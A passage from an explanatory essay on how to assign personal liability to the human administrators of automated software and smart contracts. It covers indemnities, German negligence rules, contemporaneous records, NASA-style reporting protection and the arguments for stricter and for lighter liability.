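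If an administrator meets these conditions, it is fair to consider her conduct, but not to make her pay for the whole loss. Ignoring her employer's part in the loss would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over.

### Indemnity, good faith and honest records

An indemnity, a promise to pay someone's damages and legal costs, works best if the company gives it before the administrator accepts the role, unlike the one Binance offered Arbitrum's council. It should exclude fraud and deliberate misconduct. British company law also prevents a company from indemnifying its directors against criminal fines and regulators' penalties, so directors still bear those personally.

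German labour courts already divide losses according to how careless an employee was. An employee who causes a loss at work through slight negligence pays her employer nothing. For ordinary negligence the two share the cost, and for gross negligence or intent she normally bears all of it, although courts may reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to her pay. If an injured outsider sues her, her employer must cover the share she would not have to bear under these rules. This approach would work well for the insurer's employee, provided the insurer can pay.

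If legislators went further and protected every intervention made in good faith, but still punished mistaken inaction, an administrator would have a reason to stop the software at every alarm. That may be acceptable when stopping is cheap. If the insurer's prepared mode, which sends each claimant 300 euros, reduced the cost of a stop from 20,000 euros to 2,000, the right threshold for stopping would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But stopping a driverless vehicle in a tunnel, or a lending application whose users could lose their collateral, can do harm, so the law should protect a reasonable decision to stop or not to stop.

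A record made at the time is an administrator's best defence against hindsight. She could note what the alarm showed, how likely she thought a real failure was, and why she stopped the software or waited. A court could then judge her decision by what she knew when she made it. Missing records may count against her, since the UK taskforce says courts can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep relevant information.

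Someone outside the administrator's chain of command should review the alarms she ignored as well as her interventions. If reviewers look only at disasters, they will not learn how often the same decision turned out well. Aviation has a way to encourage honest reports. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it has limits for repeat offenders. An administrator with similar protection would have less reason to alter a log.

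### The argument over stricter liability

Supporters of stricter personal liability compare administrators to structural engineers, whose signatures are credible because the engineers can be sued if a building collapses. Malta's administrator may work for the firm that profits from the software. If she could be personally liable, she would have a good reason to give her manager for refusing to leave it running. Users would also have someone to claim against if the firm disappeared.

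Opponents reply that an engineer can refuse to sign until she has finished her calculations, whereas an administrator may have only minutes to diagnose code that other people wrote. Careful candidates with savings would decline the job. Those who accepted might have nothing to lose or not understand the risk, and neither group would give users the protection they expect.

Supporters answer that surgeons make urgent decisions too, and that higher fees and compulsory insurance keep people in the profession. That argument is good where insurers have enough experience to price the risk, but they have very little experience with technical administrators. Malta's 2018 Act does not require these administrators to have insurance.

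Those who want lighter liability would make the company pay victims, while the administrator would face only ordinary workplace discipline for honest mistakes. They think this would produce better decisions and more truthful reports. Their critics object that a wealthy employer could then protect her from every consequence that matters. This objection is weaker if the protection excludes gross negligence, abuse and concealment, and if a regulator can still ban her from the role.

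Lighter personal liability for the administrator is better where a company can pay the victims. Where a smart contract has no company behind it, it is fairest to require the administrator to carry insurance and to limit her liability for honest mistakes to the amount insured. If the premium were 50,000 euros a year, insurance for a contract that holds 5 million euros would cost its users 1 per cent of their deposits a year. If users will not pay that, the contract's terms should include a warning that nobody has promised to compensate them.
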